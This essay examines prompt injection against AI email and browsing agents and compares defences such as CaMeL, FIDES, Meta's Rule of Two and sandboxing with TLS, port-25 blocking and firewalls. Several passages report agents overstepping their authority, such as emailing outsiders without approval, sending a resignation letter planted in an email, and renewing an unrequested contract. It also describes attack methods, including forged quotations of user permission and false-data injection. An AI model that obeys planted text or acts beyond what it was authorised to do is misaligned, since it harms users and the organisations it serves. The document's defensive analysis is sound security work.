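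In one experiment, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to another copy that served as the agent. A judge model read each exchange and suggested improvements. The user had not authorised any reply in any of the 150 scenarios, and the attacker made three separate series of up to 15 attempts in each. At least one attempt succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The best of these emails, unchanged, worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

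The most successful method was to forge a quotation from an earlier message in which the user gave the agent permission. The agent had recognised the original claim as the sender's own, but it treated the quotation as an instruction from the user. An attack counted as successful if the agent sent any email, so the 96.7% does not measure how often data was stolen.

Agents also exceeded their authority when no one was deceiving them. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task the agent was allowed to do with an unauthorised request to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside communication needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

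### Does the argument rule out a defence?

From these cases, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an agent can't avoid all such attacks without also refusing some legitimate requests. They present the general argument informally and prove a limited version of it. Take two situations that look identical to the agent when it has to decide. In one, the head of department approved the refund. In the other, an attacker made the approval up. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability *p* in both. Then:

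- the probability of carrying out the attack is *p*;
- the probability of blocking the legitimate refund is 1 − *p*.

The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Better training can't change this, because the agent has no information that distinguishes the two situations. The same reasoning applies to designs that shut out external content, such as CaMeL, which would block the refund even when the approval was genuine.

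The proof depends entirely on the two situations looking the same, as the paper states. It doesn't show that every system has such a pair, and a reliable check can tell the two situations apart. If the agent can look up approvals in the organisation's records, it will find an entry for the genuine refund but not for the invented one. The argument therefore supports giving agents ways to verify claims, but doesn't show that every defence must fail.

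The 96.7% attack fits this reading. A forged quotation from the user is relatively easy to check because the mail provider keeps a copy of what the user has sent. Software could search for the quoted message and give the agent the result, much as Wu and colleagues' defence did for false claims about the mailbox. The test agent had no such tool, and its instructions barred it from asking the user. The experiment therefore measures how easily an attacker can deceive an agent that must either accept a claim unchecked or refuse.

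Each verification method covers only some claims, though. The sent folder won't contain permission that the user gave over the phone. No record can show whether an important client will leave if the agent delays a reply, another of the study's examples. Attacks that relied on this kind of persuasion rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6 but reached a 79.0% success rate on GPT-5.2, although the attacker sometimes also falsely claimed permission despite instructions not to.

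When the agent can't check a claim, the theorem doesn't determine which mistake is worse. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an attack and that asking the user takes attention worth $1. If a successful attack would cost $10,000, acting without asking loses an average of $10 per request, so the agent should ask. If the worst result is an unnecessary acknowledgement that costs $100 to sort out, the average loss is only 10 cents, so the agent can send the acknowledgement without asking.

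## Leaving the old part untrusted and placing the guarantee outside it

People can bank online even though forged packets still cross the Internet and most DNS answers are still unsigned. This is possible because engineers in the 1990s wrote programs that treat the network as hostile and run their checks at the two ends of a connection. Some designs for AI agents apply the same strategy to the model. They assume that planted text will sometimes manipulate the model, and use ordinary software to limit what the agent can do as a result.

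### SSH and the TLS handshake

Tatu Ylönen, a researcher at Helsinki University of Technology, wrote Secure Shell (SSH) in 1995 after an intruder captured passwords on the university's network. At the time, administrators controlled remote machines with programs that sent passwords unencrypted or accepted commands from any listed address, a weakness exploited in the attack on TCP sequence numbers. An SSH server has a public and a private key. The user's program stores the public key on the first connection, and on every later one the server must prove that it holds the private key. An attacker who forges the server's address can receive the connection but can't prove this, so the program stops with a warning. The first connection is more vulnerable because the user has no stored key to compare.

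Browsers visit new sites all the time, so they need another way to recognise a server. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that HTTPS uses, relies on certificates. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a domain. Each browser has a list of authorities it accepts.

Suppose a customer opens https://bank.example. In the current version, TLS 1.3, the handshake goes roughly as follows:

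1. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends *gᵃ*, a fresh random number and the name bank.example. (*g* is a public value, and the arithmetic is of a kind that makes it infeasible to work back from *gᵃ* to *a*.)
2. The server picks a secret *b* and sends *gᵇ*. Both sides can now calculate *gᵃᵇ* and derive encryption keys from it. An eavesdropper who sees only *gᵃ* and *gᵇ* cannot.
3. The server sends its certificate, and a signature over a hash of all the messages so far, made with its private key.
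4. The browser checks that an accepted authority signed the certificate, that the certificate is in date and names bank.example, and that the signature matches the public key in it.
5. Each side confirms that it has the same keys and saw the same messages. Only then does the browser send the customer's password.

Suppose a forged DNS reply has directed the browser to an attacker's machine. The attacker can copy the bank's certificate, which is public, but can't make the signature in step 3 without the bank's private key. A signature recorded from an earlier connection won't match, because the hash covers the browser's new random number. A certificate for the attacker's own domain has the wrong name, and one the attacker makes for bank.example isn't signed by an authority.

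The attacker could instead relay everything between the browser and the real bank. The bank's signature then passes the check, but it covers *gᵃ* and *gᵇ*, so the attacker can't substitute other values and can't read the data they relay. If the signature fails the check, the browser shows an error before sending anything secret. The check works without the browser ever determining whether the DNS reply, the route or the address was false.

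### The end-to-end argument

Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark gave a general reason for this design in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). They argued that some functions can be complete only if the programs at the two ends provide them, because only those programs know what a correct result is. Checks inside the network may improve performance, but they can't replace checks at the ends.

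"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network that checked every packet for errors on each hop between gateways. Programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable, but the checks did not cover data while it was in a gateway's memory. One gateway began to swap pairs of bytes as it copied data there, which corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old printouts. The same reasoning applies to encryption. If the network encrypts data for its users, they must trust it with the keys, and the data is unencrypted as it passes between the network and the program that uses it.

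IPsec, which the IETF first published in 1995, works at a lower layer than TLS. It encrypts and authenticates individual packets, usually in the operating system, so it can protect every program on a machine without changing them. But someone has to configure keys and rules at both ends, and home and office routers that rewrite packet addresses broke it until engineers devised a workaround. IPsec also usually identifies a machine or a network, whereas a browser has to check that it has reached bank.example. IPsec became common in private networks that connect an organisation's offices and staff, where one administrator controls both ends. TLS needed only a browser and a web server that supported it, although it still took two decades to become the norm on the web.

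TLS leaves several problems unsolved. Any accepted authority can issue a certificate for any domain. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued hundreds of false certificates, and someone used one for google.com to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Browser makers dropped DigiNotar and later began to require public logs of certificates, which help domain owners discover false ones after they are issued. A criminal can also get a valid certificate for a domain that resembles the bank's, and the customer's password then goes over an encrypted connection to the criminal. Attackers who can forge DNS replies can no longer read the customer's data, but they can still keep the customer from reaching the bank.

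### One request, two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an agent made of two models. The privileged model can call tools but reads only the user's request. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary software controller stores the untrusted text under names such as $VAR1, and the privileged model works only with those names.

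In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a task that exposes a flaw in this design. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, but an attacker could have added text to those notes.

1. The privileged model tells the controller to find the notes, and the controller stores them as $VAR1.
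2. At the privileged model's request, the quarantined model extracts the document's name and Bob's address from $VAR1. The controller stores them as $VAR2 and $VAR3.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the document named in $VAR2 and email it to $VAR3.

If the planted text says to delete the user's files, nothing happens, because the only model that reads it can't delete anything. But if it gives a new address for Bob, the quarantined model may return that address, and the controller will send the document to the attacker. Willison didn't notice this flaw until researchers at Google DeepMind pointed it out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

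Their own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but has the privileged one write a complete program, in a restricted form of Python, before anything reads the notes. For this task it might be:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes("Bob")
name     = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
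send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, tags every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Since `address` came from `notes`, it inherits the tags of the notes. Before running `send_email`, the interpreter calls a short policy function, which might require an address that the user supplied or already trusts. The attacker's address fails, so the interpreter stops the email or asks the user to approve it. Bob's real address would also fail if the user had never approved it, because the function doesn't check whether the notes are accurate.

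Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the main model choose one step at a time. Every piece of data has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from *x* and *y* is trusted only if both are, and

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

FIDES hides a tool result from the main model only if the result's label is more restrictive than the conversation's label at that point. In the example, it would hide the text of the notes, and a quarantined model would extract the address into another hidden variable, labelled untrusted. A policy can allow untrusted text in the body of an email but require a trusted recipient, so the call to email that address would fail. If the main model opens the variable containing the notes, the whole conversation becomes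 untrusted and the policy blocks consequential tool calls from then on.

| Design | What reads the notes | What happens to the attacker's address |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | The model that calls the tools | The model may send the document there, or follow other planted orders |
| Dual-model pattern | A model without tools | The controller sends the document there |
| CaMeL | A model without tools | The policy on `send_email` rejects it or asks the user |
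| FIDES | A model without tools, unless the main model opens the variable | The policy requires a trusted recipient and rejects it |

The reader labels also catch leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to reply to the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco has written to ask about them. A reply based on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking.

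*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. In the strictest design, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A less strict one lets the model read untrusted text, but only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. Another gives each document to a separate model that can only answer, say, whether the document is an invoice, so a malicious document can at worst cause itself to be misclassified. Two more are the dual-model pattern and CaMeL's method of writing a program first. The last removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer, in case the prompt contained pasted-in instructions.

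The comparison with TLS is weaker in one respect. The network carries encrypted data without reading it, and the receiving end can detect any change. A quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and a signature can't show whether it extracted the right one. The software around the model can check only where the answer came from and where it is going.

### Security and lost usefulness on AgentDojo

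Developers have tested most of these systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), the simulated environment that Liu also used to test detectors. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases.

With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites these results and adds that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens.

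Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. They counted 152 genuine attacker successes against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. The hidden variables alone therefore did not stop every attack. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
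| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent subject to the same policies. An agent with no protection completed 84% of tasks on average across the four settings, about 34 percentage points more than FIDES. Some of the gap arose because GPT-4o confused the names of variables. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures were intended, as when a banking task required the agent to follow instructions in a file.

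The perfect security score depends on how the researchers labeled the fields. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so none of those attacks could arrive through a field marked as trusted. A developer protecting a real mailbox doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

### When the attacker knows the defence

These results also come from fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that similar tests had overstated the strength of the 12 defences that adaptive attackers later broke in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In June 2026 they published an adaptive test of Progent, a defence that works outside the model. Progent uses ordinary code to check each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments, but a language model writes those rules and can loosen them during a task. The adaptive attack targeted that model and presented the harmful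 action as a routine step that someone had already authorised.

The agent ran on the small Qwen2.5-7B model, which also wrote the rules. The researchers used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times. Every row of the table except the last shows the share of test cases in which the attacker achieved their goal.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
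|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack was weak. It did worse on average than the standard one, probably because wording mild enough to get past the rule-writing model was also less likely to change the agent's behaviour. It also used a single handwritten template, with no automated search for better wording. Narisetty and colleagues did not test CaMeL or FIDES, so their experiment provides little evidence about either. ROPE's resistance to AutoDojo is somewhat better evidence for checks made by ordinary code.

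*INFUSE* (2026) reports a less favourable result for agents that type commands into an operating system. Neither Progent nor a simplified gate based on CaMeL's main principle measurably reduced attack success, and Progent cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where this was measured. Of the defences added in that experiment, only Meta's SecAlign training helped. The researchers limit the finding to their own adaptations. Such policies may also be hard to apply to a general-purpose command line, since one command can do almost anything.

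### Attacks that stay within the rules

An attacker who edits the meeting notes could change the name of the document without touching Bob's address. If the user trusts that address and Bob is allowed to read the substitute document, every check passes and he gets the wrong file. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that plans to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss. An attacker who plants a calendar entry can rewrite the whole message, though not change the recipient.

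Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested attacks whose planted text contained no instructions. The text led the model to mistake the attacker's data for trusted details, such as the name of a comment's author, while the agent carried on with the user's task. On an AgentDojo agent running GPT-5.2 with no added defence, ordinary injected instructions succeeded in 0.2% of test cases and the false data in 49.1%. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data affects the program's choices, stopped all 108 data attacks. Every other defence tested, including CaMeL's normal mode, let at least 22.2% through.

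Information can also leak through the pattern of an agent's actions. If an agent contacts a public website only when a private file contains a certain word, anyone watching the website learns something about the file. FIDES does not track such indirect flows, because Costa and colleagues judged that blocking them all would rule out too much ordinary work. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system.

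Like TLS, these designs do little against an attacker who only wants to stop the user's work. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found none that protects availability. If an attacker plants an address and CaMeL rejects it, Bob still doesn't get his document.

### Someone has to write the policies

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users would have to specify and maintain policies. Willison called the system the first credible mitigation he had seen that didn't rely on more AI, but said that asking ordinary users to think about security policies made him "deeply nervous". He also expected people to approve everything if the software asked too often.

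Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that if a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats that tool's output as trusted and public. This default makes FIDES easier to add to an existing agent, but one omission can let an attacker's text through as trusted. Microsoft asked developers whether to reverse the default.

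A policy that checks one call at a time also can't express every rule. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network and requires every incident ticket to be closed eventually. Their extension of CaMeL checks the whole program against such rules before running it. If the program could break one, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and tries again.

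### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Fixing the plan first works only if the user's request contains enough information to make one. An agent told to check out an online basket may find that the shop requires a login, and then that the login requires a code from an email. The agent's next step then has to depend on the content of a legitimate page, which the design prevents.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require an agent to change its plan. They counted only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, though Costa and colleagues, using a broader definition, put about a fifth in a similar category. CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks on any of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its attack success rate was also zero, but an agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker few opportunities. On GPT-4o, Progent completed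 6.7% of the tasks and DRIFT, which can revise its plan, completed 30.0%, compared with 53.3% for an undefended agent. These results probably overstate how much the defenses reduce task completion in everyday use, because Li and colleagues designed the benchmark to expose this weakness and told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation.

FIDES partly solves this. Its main model can query a quarantined model about whether an email contains a meeting request and receive only a yes or no. Planted text can make the answer wrong, but one bit is too little to hold a new instruction. The developer has to work out in advance which queries the agent will need and what it may do after each answer.

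*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that operate a computer through its screen by following a plan written in advance. A privileged model writes the plan and tries to include a branch for whatever may appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that didn't have to plan in advance. An attacker still can't add a step to the plan, but can display a fake cookie notice in an advertisement to choose which branch the agent takes. It is hard to write a policy that prevents this, because a click on a pair of screen coordinates may close a notice or open the attacker's website.

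## Limiting what a deceived component can do

CaMeL and FIDES need special software to track where each value in a task came from. A simpler approach accepts that an attacker will sometimes deceive the agent, and removes the permissions the attacker would need to benefit. Internet operators dealt with much of their spam this way, by closing off the mail servers and home connections that spammers were misusing. Researchers later traced the sales made through spam to a few banks.

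### Open relays and port 25

Most early mail servers were open relays, which accepted mail from anyone and passed it on towards any recipient. Administrators did this to help one another because connections were slow and unreliable, according to CircleID's history of SMTP. Spammers later used the relays to send bulk mail at someone else's expense.

An operator closes a relay by setting it to refuse mail unless the sender or the recipient is one of its own users. *Allowing Relaying in SMTP* (Hoffman, 2002) tracked this change in five surveys, each testing whether 500 randomly chosen servers would relay a message. The share that did fell from 51.8% in January 1998 to 17.6% in July 1999, 6.4% in January 2001 and 0.4% (two servers) in August 2002. LinuxSecurity's *Open relay spam is dying out* reports that the share of open relays among British company servers fell from 91% in 1997 to 1%.

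Spam nevertheless increased considerably between Hoffman's last two surveys, and he concluded that its volume was unrelated to the number of open relays. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a spammer needs only a few relays and Hoffman's sample covered only servers that handled mail for subscribers to certain mailing lists. Shafranovich (2003) noted in *News Article*, a post to an anti-spam mailing list, that government agencies still found more than 1,000 relay operators to write to in May 2003. The post also quotes John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who objected that banning relays would do more harm than good and lead Internet providers to impose further restrictions.

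Blocking port 25 limited what an infected home computer could do. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) write in *Click Trajectories* that blocklists and the closing of open mail proxies had pushed spammers towards botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one person's control. An infected home computer can connect directly to a recipient's mail server on port 25, the port that mail servers use among themselves. Home users rarely need to do this, because their mail programs can log in to the provider's server on a different port and send mail through it. A provider can therefore block outgoing connections to port 25 from home customers. Virus Bulletin's *South Korea to ask ISPs to block port 25 traffic* (2011) notes that this stops only the most basic kind of botnet spam.

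Brazil did this nationally in an effort that began in 2005. According to the country's computer emergency team, CERT.br (2013), mail providers agreed to move at least 90% of their customers to the other port before telephone companies blocked port 25, and the block covered only residential networks. *Port 25 Management in Brazil* (Faulhaber and Hoepers, 2013) reports that over 90% of the spam leaving the country originated abroad.

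In 2009 Brazil had over a million addresses on a widely used list of spam sources, more than any other country and 17% of the total. By 2013 it had fewer than 110,000, or 2%, and ranked 18th, according to CGI.br's *Brazil no longer in the list of top 10 countries*. But those percentages imply that the worldwide total fell only from roughly 5.9 million to 5.5 million. The rounded figures make this comparison imprecise, but it suggests that infected computers in other countries began sending much of the spam that Brazilian ones had sent.

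Port blocking also left the machines infected. In *Re: ISP port blocking practice*, Bush (2010) asked other network operators for data on blocking. One replied that infected machines behind a block switch to webmail, social networks or flooding attacks, and would go back to sending spam directly if the provider lifted the block.

### Firewalls and the trusted interior

A firewall protects a whole organisation in a similar way. It sits where the internal network meets the Internet and compares each packet with a list of rules about addresses, protocols and ports. Typical rules let employees open connections to the outside and receive the replies, but allow new connections from outside only to a few public servers.

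Firewalls spread quickly in the 1990s because one administrator could protect thousands of badly secured machines without changing any of them. But the machines themselves stayed badly secured. In 1990 Bill Cheswick of Bell Labs described such a network as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". Computers inside the firewall trusted one another much as ARPANET hosts had, so an attacker who got into one could often reach the rest.

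Attackers could get past a firewall through infected laptops, email attachments and suppliers' connections. In January 2003 the Slammer worm entered the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's line that bypassed the firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, though the reactor was already shut down. After intruders broke into Google in 2009, the company no longer trusted a machine simply for being on its internal network. It began checking the user and the device on every request, an approach now called zero trust.

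An agent that reads mail has the same weakness as the old internal networks behind firewalls. The firewall lets an email through because the organisation wants to receive mail, and the agent then reads a stranger's text while holding an employee's permissions.

### Cutting off the money

Levchenko and colleagues studied what happens after spam arrives. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, visited the advertised sites and placed over 100 orders. One advertisement for pills led to a domain from a Russian registrar, a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

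The researchers then compared how easily sellers could replace each of these services.

| Service | Concentration | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | One registrar handled almost 40% of advertised domains | Often under $1 per domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | One provider hosted just over 10% of the web servers | Available on demand, from thousands of companies or on hacked machines |
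| Card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of advertised goods | Days or weeks of checks, plus set-up fees |

Sellers needed Visa or MasterCard to reach their Western customers, and few banks would knowingly take such business. The 95% figure is an estimate because the researchers had bank details for only 76 purchases and assumed that sites selling for the same organisation used the same bank.

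The card networks and brand owners soon put the idea into practice, and *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) measured the results. A brand owner would place a test order and complain to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and threatened it with fines. In all but a few cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days.

McCoy and colleagues compared what sellers did after losing 48 accounts that had drawn complaints and 185 that had not. The next order went through a different bank in 69% of cases with a complaint and 45% of those without. No further order succeeded in 21% of cases with a complaint and 18% of those without, so a complaint usually made a seller switch banks and only occasionally put it out of business. Switching was expensive because banks held back part of a seller's revenue to cover future claims and could keep it. These losses sometimes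 exceeded $1 million.

Complaints worked best against counterfeit software. One manufacturer pursued every new account the sellers opened, and in early 2012 a participant in an underground forum wrote that all the sales programmes had closed. The complaints may not have been the only cause, because a banking crisis in November 2011, at about the time they began, affected one of the Latvian banks that handled the sellers' payments.

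Sellers responded by phoning customers to check that they were genuine. By 2016 their payment processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers, according to McCoy (2016). Changing payment methods was harder, because the customers had to change too. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) examined the leaked database of a service that flooded websites with traffic for a fee. After the service lost PayPal and turned to Bitcoin, customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to follow.

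Prompt injection has no comparable bottleneck. The fake documentation page that Zscaler found contained instructions for agents to pay in cryptocurrency, which involves no bank, and an attacker who steals files needs no payment system. But an attacker can gain only from what the agent is able to do, and the agent's developer controls that.

### An assistant with mail, files and web access

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its present task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it among eight security principles in 1975, and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents. In the paper's example, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool returns an instruction to pay an attacker $500. The paper proposes a permanent agent that keeps the user's personal details and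 a temporary one that deals with outside services. The temporary agent gets only the details the trip requires, and the software deletes it afterwards, so a deceived agent can't reveal details it never received or carry the attacker's instructions into the next task.

An assistant might be able to read and send mail, read and edit files, and open web pages. The user asks it to summarise the morning's mail, and one message contains planted text that deceives it. What the attacker can achieve depends on the assistant's other permissions.

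| Permission removed | Harms that vanish | Harms that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sending mail | Phishing in the user's name; leaks by email | Leaks through web addresses; damaged files |
| Opening web pages | Leaks through web addresses; injections from web pages | Leaks by email; phishing; damaged files |
| Sending mail and opening web pages | Phishing; leaks by either route | Damaged files |
| Editing files | Damaged files | Leaks by either route; phishing |
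| All access to files | Leaked and damaged files | Leaks of mail; phishing |
| Reading mail from strangers | Injections in that mail | All the other harms, if the planted text arrives in a web page or a shared file |

In every row, the assistant can still give the user a false summary. Removing the obvious permission in the first row may not be enough, because EchoLeak got data out of Copilot through the address of an image. "Opening web pages" therefore has to include anything the chat window loads automatically.

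Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this reasoning into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy input;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Under Meta's rule, an agent should not work without supervision, such as human approval, if it needs to [A] process untrusted content, [B] access private data and [C] communicate externally. The rule draws on a similar policy for the Chromium browser and on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of these three properties. For an email assistant, the developer could remove [A] by accepting only mail from trusted senders, [B] by keeping the assistant away from real data, or [C] by restricting whom it can write to. Accepting only mail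 from trusted senders may still let in untrusted content, because a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email.

An agent can also change its combination partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Planted text from the web may still be in the context window, but it can no longer make the agent send anything out.

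The rule doesn't distinguish between degrees of harm. An agent that can refund $5 and one that can transfer $5 million both have property [C]. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it doesn't prevent lesser harms such as false information in the agent's answer.

### Limits on outgoing traffic and sandboxes

Developers can also narrow a permission instead of removing it. They often limit an agent to a list of approved destinations, but in EchoLeak an approved Microsoft service passed the data on to the attacker. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an industry brief, describes a different check that lets the agent automatically open only addresses that are already publicly indexed. An address containing a user's secret is almost certainly new, so the agent won't open it automatically. An attacker could try to evade this check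 by publishing one page for each letter of the alphabet and having the agent visit them in the order that spells the secret.

A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can run programs without reaching the rest of the computer or network. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a coding agent that reads an instruction to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent may follow the instruction, but rules on the code repository block both changes. The agent can propose code but can't put it into use, so the attacker may waste the agent's time without affecting the finished product.

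OpenAI advises companies to identify the most serious action an agent can complete without approval from an independent person or system. It also acknowledges that strict controls can push employees towards tools with fewer controls.

### OpenAI on living with prompt injection

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* had already compared prompt injection to online scams in December 2025 and said that it "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI had trained a model to attack it, and one successful attack was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter.

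OpenAI retrained Atlas on attacks of this kind. It also advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need for a task, to check each confirmation request, and to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed."

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) puts more weight on containment. OpenAI says the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by deceit. One 2025 email, posing as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, worked in 50% of tests. Filters on incoming text usually miss such attacks, according to OpenAI, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie.

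OpenAI recommends treating an agent like a customer service employee who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer's software caps the refunds. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard called Safe Url, which checks whether anything about to be sent to a third party contains information from the conversation. If it does, Safe Url either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer and has the agent try another way. OpenAI says the model itself refuses in most of the attacks the company knows of, but gives no success rate for Safe Url.

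The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. It is misleading in at least one respect, because copies of a model react much more alike than people do. An attacker who finds wording that works can therefore reuse it on many users. However, OpenAI can retrain every copy it runs, which no employer can do with its staff.

An agent can also stay within its spending cap and still act outside its task. OpenAI's guide for companies describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The supplier is approved and the price is under the limit, so the agent renews the subscription and commits the company to a contract nobody asked for. Permissions broad enough for useful work will usually allow some actions like this, whether the cause is an attacker or a mistake.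 The guide recommends requiring separate approval for new commitments.

### Do people read approval requests?

Browser makers have long relied on users to make such decisions. When a website's certificate fails the browser's checks, the browser shows a warning, and for most sites the user can choose to continue. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) measured how users responded to over 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 33.0% of Firefox's. They continued past no more than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in either browser.

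Many certificate warnings were false alarms caused by careless website owners, so ignoring them was often harmless, but doing so taught people that warnings meant little. The difference between the browsers suggests that design matters too, although their users may also have differed. Websites can now remove the choice with a setting called HSTS, which makes the browser refuse to continue after a certificate error.

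Figures for agents look similar. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most requests are legitimate, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, and the figure doesn't prove that users had stopped reading. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have grown tired of approving each step, or found it more effective to watch the agent and interrupt when something looked wrong. Watching is less effective against an attack that needs only one tool call.

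The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals that users click through can create "the illusion of oversight". One remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic said in 2025 that sandboxing Claude Code had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't affect anything outside the sandbox. OpenAI says a request should state the action's effect and destination, such as which file will go to whom, and not just name a familiar tool.

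Approval also comes too late to prevent some harms. If an assistant reads confidential files and then has to ask before sending an email, the user can stop that email, but the assistant may still be able to leak the files by another route.

### Enforcing the rules in the network

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, University of Chicago, 2026) proposes putting the controls around the agent. Each agent gets a "sidecar", a separate program that intercepts every tool call, message and outside request. A control centre that the agent can't reach sends the rules to the sidecars. By default an agent can't send data anywhere. For each task, it receives a permission that specifies the destination, the kind of data and the purpose.

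The sidecar handles clear cases with fixed rules, such as a list of permitted tools. It sends doubtful cases to a component that considers the context. It then allows the action, blocks it, removes part of the data or asks the user. The sidecar resembles a firewall, but the design treats the agent inside as untrusted and mainly controls what leaves.

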